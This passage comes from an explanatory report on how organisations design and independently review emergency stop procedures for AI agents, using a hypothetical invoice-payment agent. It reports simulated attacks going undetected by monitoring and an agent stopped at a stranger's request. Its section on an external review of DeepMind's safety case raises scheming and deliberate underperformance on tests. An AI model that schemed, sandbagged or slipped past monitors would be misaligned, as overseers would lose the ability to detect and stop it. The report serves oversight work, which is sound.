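Thirty minutes may still be far too long. The reported rule doesn't require a pause while the responders investigate, so the invoice agent could send another 3,600 payments before anyone had to stop it. The limit makes more sense for a research laboratory, where an alert may take time to understand and an unnecessary pause can interrupt a long experiment. A company copying the rule should set the limit by how much harm its own agent can do per minute.

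A 30-minute limit also starts only when a monitor raises an alert, so it does nothing about an attack the monitor misses. In July, OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it, Perez reports. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios. That would be a large improvement, but it is the company's own claim about an incident whose details it already knew. According to Anthropic figures reported by Axios, half of 40 simulated attacks designed to test the company's monitoring went undetected in all ten trials, and only 8 were detected every time.

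Responders can also avoid the rule by calling an alert false. The published accounts don't explain what evidence they need to do this, and a tired engineer with four minutes left has a reason to accept a weak explanation. The invoice company could require her to write down the cause of the alarm and have a second person confirm it before the deadline. If they couldn't agree, the pause would go ahead.

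OpenAI's longer-term goal is for its monitoring to shut down activity automatically when a problem is severe enough. This would nearly eliminate decision time, but a false alarm would stop the work before anyone could intervene.

### Who may order a stop

In its August advice, the NCSC calls for named responsibility for an agent's operation and the ability to halt it immediately. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting." The procedure has to name a role that somebody fills at all hours and a backup who takes over automatically if that person doesn't answer.

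The procedure also has to specify how to authenticate a stop order, because one agent has already shut itself down at a stranger's request. The invoice company could accept stop orders only from the duty officer's login, with a telephone call-back if the login fails.

Perez tried to measure how often a lack of authority is the obstacle. He analysed 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80 percent. In 340 of those 972, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, about 52 percent of all the incidents, a stop was possible but absent. Perez attributes 506 of these cases to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology.

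Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident using questions that Perez had fixed in advance. In 80 percent of cases they agreed about what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent did they agree about whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez settled the disagreements using a set of rules and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

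Much of the disagreement was about operators who could have switched off their own system but had no duty to. A coder can reasonably call that either an unused stop or a missing legal authority, and the models split on 273 of the 972 cases. When no other rule applied, Perez counted these as unused stops, which makes the figure of 506 more cautious but may inflate the figure of 340.

The finding that the missing element was mostly legal depends heavily on another rule. Perez had the models count harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule as a reason in 249 of the 506 cases. When Perez reclassified as technical only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, the legal share fell from 80 to 68 percent. If all 249 counted as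 technical, it would fall to about 41 percent. Perez's classification is defensible, but someone who thinks the real problem with deepfakes is the lack of reliable screening would reach a different main finding from the same data.

For agents, the result is reversed even under Perez's own coding. The missing element was legal in 5 cases and technical in 30, though only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest were vehicles and robots. Perez also uses "legal authority" mostly to mean the power of a court, regulator or other body to compel a stop. The invoice company already has the right to stop its own agent, but its duty officer may lack her employer's permission to do so, which the study didn't measure. The 340 unused stops are closer to her situation and are a reason to test whether people use the authority they have.

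### Graded actions

People may hesitate to use a procedure whose only option is one very large stop, which is a reason to use graded stops like those in MuleSoft's product. According to Axios, the product also blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the company claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer should test each level separately, because a smaller stop is useful only if the system can make the distinction that stop depends on.

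Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The invoice company could face the same problem on a smaller scale if its procedure required staff to block one supplier but the payment software could only block a whole country.

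IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three useful categories according to what happens to the machine's power.

A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately, without controlling how it comes to rest. The equivalent for the invoice agent is to revoke every payment key and end all 40 sessions immediately. This is the fastest option, but it may leave the company's accounts without a record of a payment that the bank has received. If nobody reconciles the accounts with the bank's records, someone may later pay that invoice again.

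In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power until it has stopped in a controlled way, and then the power is cut. The agent would accept no new invoices, and each session would finish or cancel its current payment and record the result. Then the operator would revoke the keys and end the sessions. This leaves cleaner accounts, but it relies on software that may be faulty. The procedure therefore needs a time limit, such as 60 seconds, after which the operator uses a category 0 stop on any session still running.

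A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on. The sessions would pause but keep their memory and access, so they could resume within seconds. This suits a company that wants to pause first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm causes little disruption. But the agent would still have its keys, and a fault in the scheduling software could restart it. For a similar reason, the standard doesn't accept category 2 for a machine's emergency stop. The company can reduce the risk by asking the bank to suspend the keys during the pause and restore them afterwards.

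Cutting a machine's power leaves it unable to act, but an agent has no single power supply to cut. The equivalent of category 0 for an agent therefore takes several actions, and the procedure has to list all of them.

### When a correction makes things worse

People under pressure often try to repair a system before stopping it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and one of its attempted repairs added to the damage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

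Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one. On that server, incoming orders set off a function the firm hadn't used for years, which kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While trading continued, the technology staff tried a natural remedy and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But those servers still had the old function, so incoming orders set it off there as well.

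According to the order, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident, and they were diagnosing the fault in a live market. A written procedure might have required them to disconnect the servers from the market before changing them.

The invoice company could easily make the same mistake. Its engineers might respond to the duplicates by reinstalling last week's version of the agent. That version might be unable to read the changed database, and might therefore treat every invoice as unpaid. The procedure should require a pause before any rollback and specify what staff should see afterwards. For example, it might require staff to process twenty invoices on a test copy and leave the live agent paused if any duplicate appears.

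### The safe state and proof that activity has ended

As with a chemical reactor, switching an AI system off is sometimes the wrong way to make it safe. In its guide to the human-oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose because of a faulty sensor. Turning the pump off would prevent the wrong dose but could leave the patient without insulin, so a safe state would have to include another way of getting the right dose.

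The invoice company's safe state has to include a way to pay the few suppliers who can't wait. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a defined minimum of service while an AI system is stopped, without having to restore normal service at once. The invoice company could do the same voluntarily by keeping a short list of urgent suppliers and making sure two employees can pay them by hand. It might also ask whether it needs an agent for this job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk. An ordinary program that pays approved invoices once a day could serve as the fallback or replace the agent permanently.

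The company can also make a late stop less damaging. Perez suggests requiring a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions, such as holding a transfer before settlement. If the bank held each payment for 45 minutes, none of the 4,440 payments in the slow scenario would be final when the stop took effect at minute 37. Staff would have about eight minutes to cancel the earliest ones, so the procedure would need a command that cancels all held payments at once. The hold would also delay every correct payment by 45 minutes, and Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them.

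Some activity can continue after an agent is stopped, so an emergency stop may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, according to NCSC advice reported by Gulf News. To confirm that activity has ended, staff need evidence from outside the agent. The invoice company can check the bank's record, which the agent cannot edit.

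The observation period must be longer than the longest retry delay in any part of the system. If a queue retries failed payments every fifteen minutes, staff who watch for only ten minutes may declare the agent stopped five minutes before the next payment leaves. An engineer can find the retry interval in the queue's settings. The procedure should state it beside the observation period, so that whoever changes one remembers to change the other.

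### Notification and restart

The first people to notify are those who can still prevent harm. For the invoice company, this means the bank, which may be able to hold payments that the company can't recall. The finance director comes next, and staff can notify suppliers who were paid twice once they have identified them. A reviewer can test this part easily by calling the numbers on page 2 at night.

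People outside the organisation also need a way to warn it. According to Professional Security, the NCSC advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to recognise when an agent's activity comes from them. Hugging Face lacked this identifying information in July. If a supplier notices three identical payments before the company does, the supplier needs a telephone number that reaches the duty officer.

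Lawmakers have given restarts little attention. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Companies therefore have to write their own restart conditions. Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who can approve a restart. Otherwise, whoever is losing the most money from the stoppage may end up making the decision.

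The first condition for restarting an agent should be that staff have saved the evidence, because a restart may overwrite the memory and records that would explain the fault. Perez recommends keeping essential records where an agent can't alter them. The second condition should be that somebody has shown that the repair works. Following the June order, Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that the government had pointed to. Both sides could then check whether the classifier blocked that bypass, although blocking one known bypass doesn't rule out others.

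The invoice company's test with 200 old invoices has the same weakness, because it checks only for the fault the staff already know about. Starting with a single session limits the damage if a fault remains after the repair. One session can send at most 180 payments in an hour, compared with 7,200 if all 40 start together.

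## Choosing reviewers who are independent of the authors

The invoice company now has a written procedure, and someone other than its author should check it. An engineer on the salaries team could do it this week at no extra cost, while an outside firm would take a month and charge a fee. Even though she works for the company, the engineer may be freer than the firm to write what she thinks if the head of the payments team picks the firm, approves its bill and edits its draft report.

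### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the professional engineering association IEEE, divides independence into three kinds, which the 2004 edition calls technical, managerial and financial (IEEE, 2005).

Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in developing the system and work out for themselves what problem it solves and how. They also use their own tools where they can, because a fault in a shared tool can hide an error from both authors and reviewers. At the invoice company, a technically independent reviewer would compile her own list of the agent's keys before opening the author's.

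Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation and decide what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and the developers' managers at the same time, without anyone's prior approval. If the payments team lets a reviewer examine only daytime shutdowns, the reviewer doesn't have this independence. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developers can't end an awkward review by spending the money on something else.

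A reviewer can be independent in one way but not in another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, so the Shuttle programme's managers couldn't give it orders. But the programme funded part of this work, so the office depended financially on the people it was checking.

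### How much independence a system needs

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, ties the assessor's independence to the harm a failure could do. IEC (1997) set out the scale in a draft of the first edition:

| Typical consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
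| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the 2010 edition has the same steps for its four safety integrity levels, which express how reliably a safety function must work. Where the table allows two kinds of assessor, Yokogawa recommends the more independent one, though it also sells such assessments.

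An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron, which makes industrial controls, says an in-house unit may qualify if it has the necessary skills and its management and resources are separate from the developers'. Other companies may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person.

IEC's scale has no obvious place for the invoice agent, whose errors lose money but injure nobody. IEEE's standard includes financial loss. It assigns an integrity level from 1 to 4 based on how severe an error's consequences would be and how often the conditions for the error arise. If a run of duplicate payments would be a major loss and the conditions for it arose occasionally, the agent would be at level 3. For that level, IEEE considers a separate review team with its own staff and budget appropriate, though the team may still report to whoever manages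 the whole project. If the loss would be smaller, the agent would be at level 1 or 2, and the engineer from the salaries team might be enough.

A frontier developer whose model could contribute to mass deaths is at the top of IEC's scale and needs an independent organisation to do the review. On IEEE's scale, an error with catastrophic consequences is level 3 even if the conditions for it arise infrequently, and level 4 if they are common. Level 4 generally calls for all three kinds of independence. The developer therefore couldn't justify a purely in-house review just by arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely.

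### The model from algorithmic trading

Securities regulators already require something close to a reviewed stop procedure. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The invoice company's equivalent would be a command that cancels every payment the bank is still holding, along with a record of which session sent each one. The kill functionality cannot cancel executed orders, just as the company's command could not cancel settled payments.

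Article 9 requires the firm to assess and validate its own algorithms, governance and business continuity arrangements every year. The risk management function writes the validation report with help from staff with the technical knowledge, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy any deficiencies the report identifies.

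Under this arrangement, the people who build the algorithms contribute what they know but don't write the conclusions. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge those responsible for the trading. Under Article 2, compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does. But everyone involved may work for the same firm, because Article 9 doesn't require an outside reviewer. A firm without an internal audit function doesn't have to arrange a substitute for the second check.

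The yearly assessment also includes a stress test. Article 10 requires the firm to show that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If the invoice agent made 120 payments in its busiest minute of that period, the company would test its stop at 240 payments per minute. A reviewer could easily adopt the same rule, which would keep the authors from choosing a light load for the test.

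### Independence against knowledge of the system

Outside reviewers may notice problems that insiders no longer see, but they first have to learn the system. IEEE lists access to knowledgeable staff as the benefit of an internal review, but warns that internal reviewers may share the assumptions that led the authors to miss an error. The US Air Force told the National Academies that the farther a review team was from the developers' daily work, the later the developers received its findings. If the invoice company changes its agent every week, a report that takes two months may describe a version that is no longer in use.

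*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for AI between outside auditors, who may lack access to critical information, and internal ones, who may have a conflict of interest. A buyer should also ask what a seller means by "third party". Kim and colleagues define it as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the engineer from the salaries team could qualify.

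The main candidates differ roughly as follows:

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | Pressure on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague from another team | Most documents and systems, and whom to ask about them | Works with the authors and may need their help next month |
| Internal audit unit | Records and staff across the company, though it may know little about agents | Its employer would like a clean report |
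| Outside firm that the company pays | Whatever the contract and the authors let it see | Wants the company to hire it again |
| Assessor assigned by a regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, with much to learn at first | Depends on the regulator for work and on the company for explanations |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Daily work, including near misses that nobody writes down | Makes friends there, and may lose access after a harsh report |

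IEEE uses "embedded" for a developer's own staff who work beside the authors and attend the same meetings, and it rates their independence as minimal in all three respects. The National Academies warn that such reviewers may unconsciously approve the group's faulty decisions. An outside body could employ embedded evaluators, which would make them financially independent of the developer. It would probably also have to rotate them, because people who work in the same office for a year start to adopt each other's assumptions.

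Organisations can combine these options. In the Shuttle programme, each development contractor had an internal team that checked the software against its requirements, while two outside contractors examined selected parts, one of them concentrating on ascent and descent. The invoice company could have the salaries engineer check every step and pay an outsider to examine only the part that would do the most damage if it were wrong, such as the evidence that payments have ended. A frontier developer could divide the work the same way, but the outsiders would need to choose which part they examined. Otherwise the developer could send them to the part it had already checked most carefully.

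### Who pays the reviewer

An outside reviewer who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" because they want the laboratories to keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reports. This is one person's testimony and doesn't show that any auditor has softened a finding. But the pressure can influence auditors without their noticing, for example when they decide which of two doubtful points to leave out.

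Environmental auditing provides much stronger evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for a different system, in which they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. The other 240 factories continued as before. Engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

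Under the old arrangement, the auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeated measurements found that 59 percent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

However, the researchers changed more than the auditors' independence. The auditors no longer depended on the factory for work or pay, but they also knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and later they could lose a bonus. An auditor who expects a second measurement has a reason to be honest even if the factory is paying. The experiment therefore shows that the changes worked in combination, but not how much of the improvement came from independence alone.

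The experiment also dealt with false measurements, while much of a procedure review is judgement. Two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a trigger is clear enough, so their reports are harder to score than a pollution reading. But a second reviewer can easily repeat some parts of a review, such as calling the same telephone numbers at night or counting the same keys.

If California assigned auditors to AI companies, it would copy one element of the Gujarat package. The state's expert group also suggests funding a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, so it apparently expects the companies to keep paying those fees. The state could instead collect the fees and pay the auditors itself. A private company can do something similar on a small scale. For example, the invoice company's board could choose the outside firm, pay it a fixed fee in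 advance, and have someone else repeat a random tenth of the checks.

### AI models as reviewers

A language model can review a procedure in minutes and doesn't need the authors' goodwill. But if the same model helped to write the procedure, it may miss its own mistakes. For example, a model that treats "task cancelled" as proof that the agent has stopped may write this into the confirmation step and later approve it in review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that even two organisations with all three of IEEE's kinds of independence can share blind spots if they use the same or related models. It therefore proposes measuring independence for each author-reviewer pair.

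Some steps in a procedure are harder than others. Suppose half the steps are easy, and on these the author makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 10 percent of mistakes. On the hard half, both figures are 50 percent. Mistakes then get through on 1 percent of the easy steps and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 13 percent of all steps. Averaged over all steps, the author's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate are each 30 percent, and multiplying these averages would give only 9 percent. The difference of four percentage points is the covariance, which measures how much the two tend to fail on the same steps.

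Ghanem's measure, the coincident-failure ratio, compares the two figures:

*ρ* = *E* / (*F* × *M*)

*E* is the share of all the author's steps that contain a mistake and still pass review. *F* is the share of steps the author gets wrong, and *M* is the share of mistakes planted by somebody else that the reviewer misses. In the example, *ρ* is 0.13 / 0.09, or about 1.4. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a higher value means the reviewer misses the author's mistakes more often than other people's.

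A reviewer that misses 90 percent of all mistakes, whoever made them, scores a perfect *ρ* of 1, so a good *ρ* doesn't show that a reviewer is good. The ratio can also rise for reasons other than shared training. In the example, it rose because the author and the reviewer found the same steps hard, and it would also rise if the planted mistakes were too obvious. Testers can partly correct for this by giving the same mistakes to a related model, an unrelated model and a person, and comparing the results. Ghanem proposes a similar comparison between kinds of reviewer but has not run it.

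The existing evidence comes mainly from studies of programming and of models judging other models' answers. In a 2026 preprint that Ghanem cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of one program using 23 models. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped even though the versions were not independent. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. These studies did not test reviews of shutdown procedures. If the same pattern holds for those reviews, AI reviewers will be least reliable on vague triggers and unclear authority, which are common faults in such procedures.

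Buying the reviewing model from a different company only partly solves the problem, because developers train on much of the same public text. An ordinary program that compares the key inventory with the bank's record would not share a language model's assumptions, but it can check only what its programmer thought of. The invoice company could use both and still have a person judge whether the procedure requires the right things. Ghanem recommends that human reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, because a person who reads the model's list first may not look beyond it.

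### The minimum terms of a review

The company and the reviewer should agree on the terms before the work starts, when neither knows what the reviewer will find. They should first decide what the review is for. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes an audit, which examines whether people follow suitable procedures, from an assessment, which judges whether the system is safe enough and whether its requirements are complete. An audit of the invoice company could confirm that staff always watch the bank's record for ten minutes after a stop. An assessor would also ask whether ten minutes is long enough, and would discover the queue that retries after fifteen minutes.

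The reviewer needs access to the running system's settings and records as well as the written procedure. She also needs to talk to staff without their managers present. Kim and colleagues' method includes interviews with everyone from leaders to end users. At the invoice company, the duty officer may be the only person who knows that the backup never answers the phone.

The contract should set a minimum number of working days for the review and a start date early enough for the company to make changes before launch. If the authors deliver documents late, the deadline should move by the same amount. If they change the agent during the review, the reviewer should get extra time to examine the change.

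The reviewer also needs the right to test the shutdown procedure at a time and under a load she chooses. The company may reasonably exclude payday or insist that the most dangerous steps be run on a test copy of the system, but it should give its reasons in writing, and the report should list every test the company refused.

The reviewer's right to publish matters most when outsiders bear the risk, as they do with a frontier developer. The developer could ask for a delay to fix a weakness, or for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but it shouldn't be able to veto a conclusion. The invoice company has less reason to publish its review, so it could be enough for the reviewer to send the unedited report to the board and the payments team on the same day.

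Finally, someone has to answer the findings. Under the process-industry standard that the 61508 Association explains, the plant owner is responsible for ensuring that assessments take place, and the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The invoice company could give its finance director the owner's role. For every finding, she would have to name a person and a date for the repair or sign a statement that the company accepts the risk. If the reviewer recommends rejection, the agent should stay off until she has answered in writing. The reviewer should decide whether a repair has resolved the finding.

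## Whether independent reviewers find more gaps

If the invoice company paid an outside reviewer and waited a month for her report, she would probably find gaps that its engineers had missed. The engineers might also find some of those gaps if they spent the month checking their procedure again, so the number of new gaps in her report doesn't show whether she is a better reviewer than they are.

The evidence on whether independent reviewers find more gaps than authors do is indirect. It comes mainly from inspections of emergency procedures at American nuclear plants and from an outside review of one AI developer's safety argument. Authors and independent reviewers did not check the same AI shutdown procedure under equal conditions in either case.

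Suppose the company's procedure starts with 100 gaps. The authors find and correct 60, and the reviewer then finds 20 of the remaining 40. She has found 20 gaps that they missed, but her detection rate is only 50 percent, compared with 60 percent for the authors. Even this comparison may be unfair to her, because the authors had probably corrected the easy ones. To find out who is better, someone would have to give both the same uncorrected text.

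A company can decide whether to hire an independent reviewer by weighing the extra gaps she would find against her fee, even if it doesn't know who is the better reviewer. Suppose 40 gaps remain, and she would find 20 of them, while the procedure's authors would find 8 on a second look. Hiring her instead would uncover 12 more gaps. But the company has to know how many the authors would find, and inspections and reviews hardly ever measure that.

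### Inspections of nuclear emergency procedures

Nuclear plant operators use emergency operating procedures to bring a malfunctioning reactor into a safe state. Like the invoice company's duty officer, they must act quickly on incomplete information. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to rewrite these procedures and submit a programme for verifying and validating them. Each plant should therefore have checked its procedures before any inspector arrived.

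The NRC began auditing the new procedures in 1984. In four audits, NRC staff found enough deficiencies to suspect that other plants had similar problems, so they planned to inspect all of them. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, in early 1988 the staff shifted their focus from whether plants were writing the procedures as promised to whether the procedures were technically adequate and operators could use them. They inspected 28 plants in this programme and published the lessons in NUREG-1358 in April 1989.

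Later inspections kept finding problems. The NRC's *Information Notice 92-76* (1992) reports that some plants had dealt with the concerns in NUREG-1358, but that inspectors still had technical concerns in most of the third-phase inspections, which began in October 1988. Common weaknesses included inadequate verification and validation. Some procedures had incorrect or missing steps. Others called for instruments that the plant lacked, equipment that operators couldn't reach, or actions that accident conditions would make impossible. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC inspected a different set of documents, the guidelines for severe accidents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that many of the 104 US plants still had work to do on training staff or updating the guidelines.

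The inspection of Crystal River 3, a Florida plant, suggests how such gaps get past a plant's own checks. A six-person NRC team spent two weeks examining 22 procedures (NRC, 1988). The plant had already reviewed them around a table, walked through them in the control room and run scenarios on a simulator. The inspectors considered this mix of methods appropriate, but the man who had written most of the procedures had also done most of the control-room walk-throughs.

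The inspectors found many places where the procedure's name for a control or gauge differed from the label on the panel. They thought the author's familiarity with his own work made these discrepancies hard for him to see, but they didn't test this by having the author check the procedure again. At their request, the plant agreed to repeat the table-top reviews and walk-throughs with different people.

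Most of the discrepancies were minor, and the inspectors saw no operator become confused by a wrong name. One gap could have been much more serious. After massive damage to the reactor core, staff might have had to operate a breaker in a building too radioactive to enter. The remedy was to close the breaker earlier, before contaminated water began circulating there. An AI procedure can contain the same mistake if one step cuts the network connection that staff need for the next.

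The inspectors found no other gap of that type, and they judged the procedures adequate for continued operation. The number of findings would have been a poor measure of what the inspection achieved, because most of them were wrong labels and the one most likely to matter in an accident was the breaker.

The inspectors also learned things by watching operators that they couldn't have learned by asking them. Operators said the procedures' aids for keeping their place were good enough, but in the walk-throughs they had trouble keeping their place when they used several procedures at once, and some marked it with a finger or a loose sheet of paper. A plant engineer could have noticed this too if she had watched her colleagues instead of reading the text, so part of outside reviewers' apparent advantage may come from their method.

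### Why the inspections can't settle the question

The NRC wanted safer procedures and had no reason to run an experiment, so it had no control group of similar plants whose staff spent as much time on a second check as the inspectors did. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the gaps the plants' own staff would have found.

Inspection teams may find more gaps simply because they have time set aside to look for them. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, for example, the NRC (1988) team's inspection ran from 6 to 21 June and included dozens of procedures, walk-throughs in the plant and eight simulator scenarios. By contrast, the NRC lists too few resources for developing and maintaining the procedures as a common weakness of plants' own programmes.

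The teams also had experience that a plant's own procedure writers were unlikely to have. Four of the Prairie Island inspectors had inspected Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, that spring, so by June they had seen how another plant wrote its procedures and where those went wrong. The Crystal River team included the NRC's resident inspector, who was stationed at the plant, so it had local knowledge as well as an outsider's view.

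At Wolf Creek, unlike Crystal River, an operating crew had validated the procedures, and the NRC (1988) inspectors didn't find any that the plant had validated improperly. The crew members worked for the plant but hadn't written the procedures, which may explain the difference. Two plants aren't enough to establish this, though, because they had different procedures, different teams inspected them, and they may have differed in other ways.

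Reviewers who didn't write a procedure may still miss its gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, studied problems at several American nuclear plants between November 1996 and January 1998. According to UCS (1998), the plants' internal auditors found none of the more than 200 problems that the plants reported in a year. Workers and NRC inspectors found some, and equipment failures revealed others. Poor procedures contributed to 44 percent of the problems, so the auditors missed many procedural gaps.

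UCS campaigns on nuclear safety and chose which plants to monitor, so its sample may not be typical. Its figures also don't show how much time the auditors had or what they looked at. Even so, a result of zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reviewer only needs to be someone other than the author. The workers who found problems were insiders too, but they used the equipment every day.

Finding a gap also doesn't correct it, so the invoice company will still have the gaps if it doesn't act on an outsider's findings. In March 1994, NRC inspectors at the Robinson plant in South Carolina considered the procedures generally adequate, but found that verification and validation lacked rigour and that the plant hadn't adequately resolved findings from earlier inspections (NRC, 1994).

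### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

An outside review of a Google DeepMind paper is closer in subject, but it examined an argument rather than a procedure. DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how six people reviewed that argument.

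The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

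The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked the logic and the evidence, and worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm. They deliberately tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They consider this a powerful way to counter the tendency of an author who believes in her system to look for evidence that it is safe.

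One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which would mean that a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause any. The reviewers countered with Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Neither required stealth, because in both cases a single change went through a privileged route and ordinary controls failed to stop it. Both events were public, so DeepMind could have found them without outside help, but it may not have been looking for examples that would weaken its premise.

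The reviewers developed their most important objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment:

| Counter-case | Main objection | Relation to DeepMind's own list of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evaluations | Narrow tests can't show that a dangerous ability is absent, and DeepMind didn't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming | The main text doesn't state whether DeepMind had listed it |
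| Reliance on human oversight | DeepMind didn't specify what the oversight consists of in practice, and AI can act faster and produce more than people can check | Builds on weaknesses that DeepMind had listed, and adds to them |
| Reliance on tests of the product | Tests of a model can't replace checks on the organisation that develops it and on how it works | The main text doesn't state whether DeepMind had listed it |

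The objection about human oversight bears most directly on stop procedures. Barrett and colleagues point out that people overseeing AI can become tired of alerts, run short of time, or trust the system too much. But DeepMind's authors had already admitted part of this weakness. An outsider who repeats an admitted weakness hasn't found anything new, although she may make it harder for the authors to ignore. In a fair comparison, the authors would list the weaknesses they know about and seal the list before the outsiders begin.

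Other findings may have reflected the reviewers' limited access more than a safety problem. The reviewers noted that DeepMind's paper had no quantitative assessment of the remaining risk and no clear description of the system it covered, but acknowledged that some supporting documents might exist unpublished. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. A reviewer at the invoice company would have a similar problem if she couldn't see the queue's settings.

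Many of the concerns the reviewers later developed were already in their combined notes from the first reading of DeepMind's safety case. Those with more experience in AI, model testing and safety assurance saw more problems at that stage. The reviewers spent much of the remaining time turning doubts into arguments and filling in analyses DeepMind hadn't provided. If they had been able to question DeepMind throughout, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information.

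In one step of the review, two reviewers formally weighed how strongly each piece of evidence supported DeepMind's claims. They found that the exercise made them think more carefully, but its results weren't directly useful. A company reviewing a payment agent could reasonably skip this step and have several experienced people read the procedure separately.

The reviewers concluded that their work demonstrated the value of external review. It does show that outsiders can find substantial weaknesses using only a published paper. But the reviewers judged their own findings, and Robin Bloomfield, who helped design the review, also co-wrote the assurance framework they used as a standard. DeepMind's authors didn't spend another four person-months attacking their own case, so the review can't show how many of these weaknesses they would have found themselves.

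### Four explanations for an outsider's advantage

If outside reviewers do find more gaps, at least four reasons could explain it, and a company would spend its money differently depending on which matters most.

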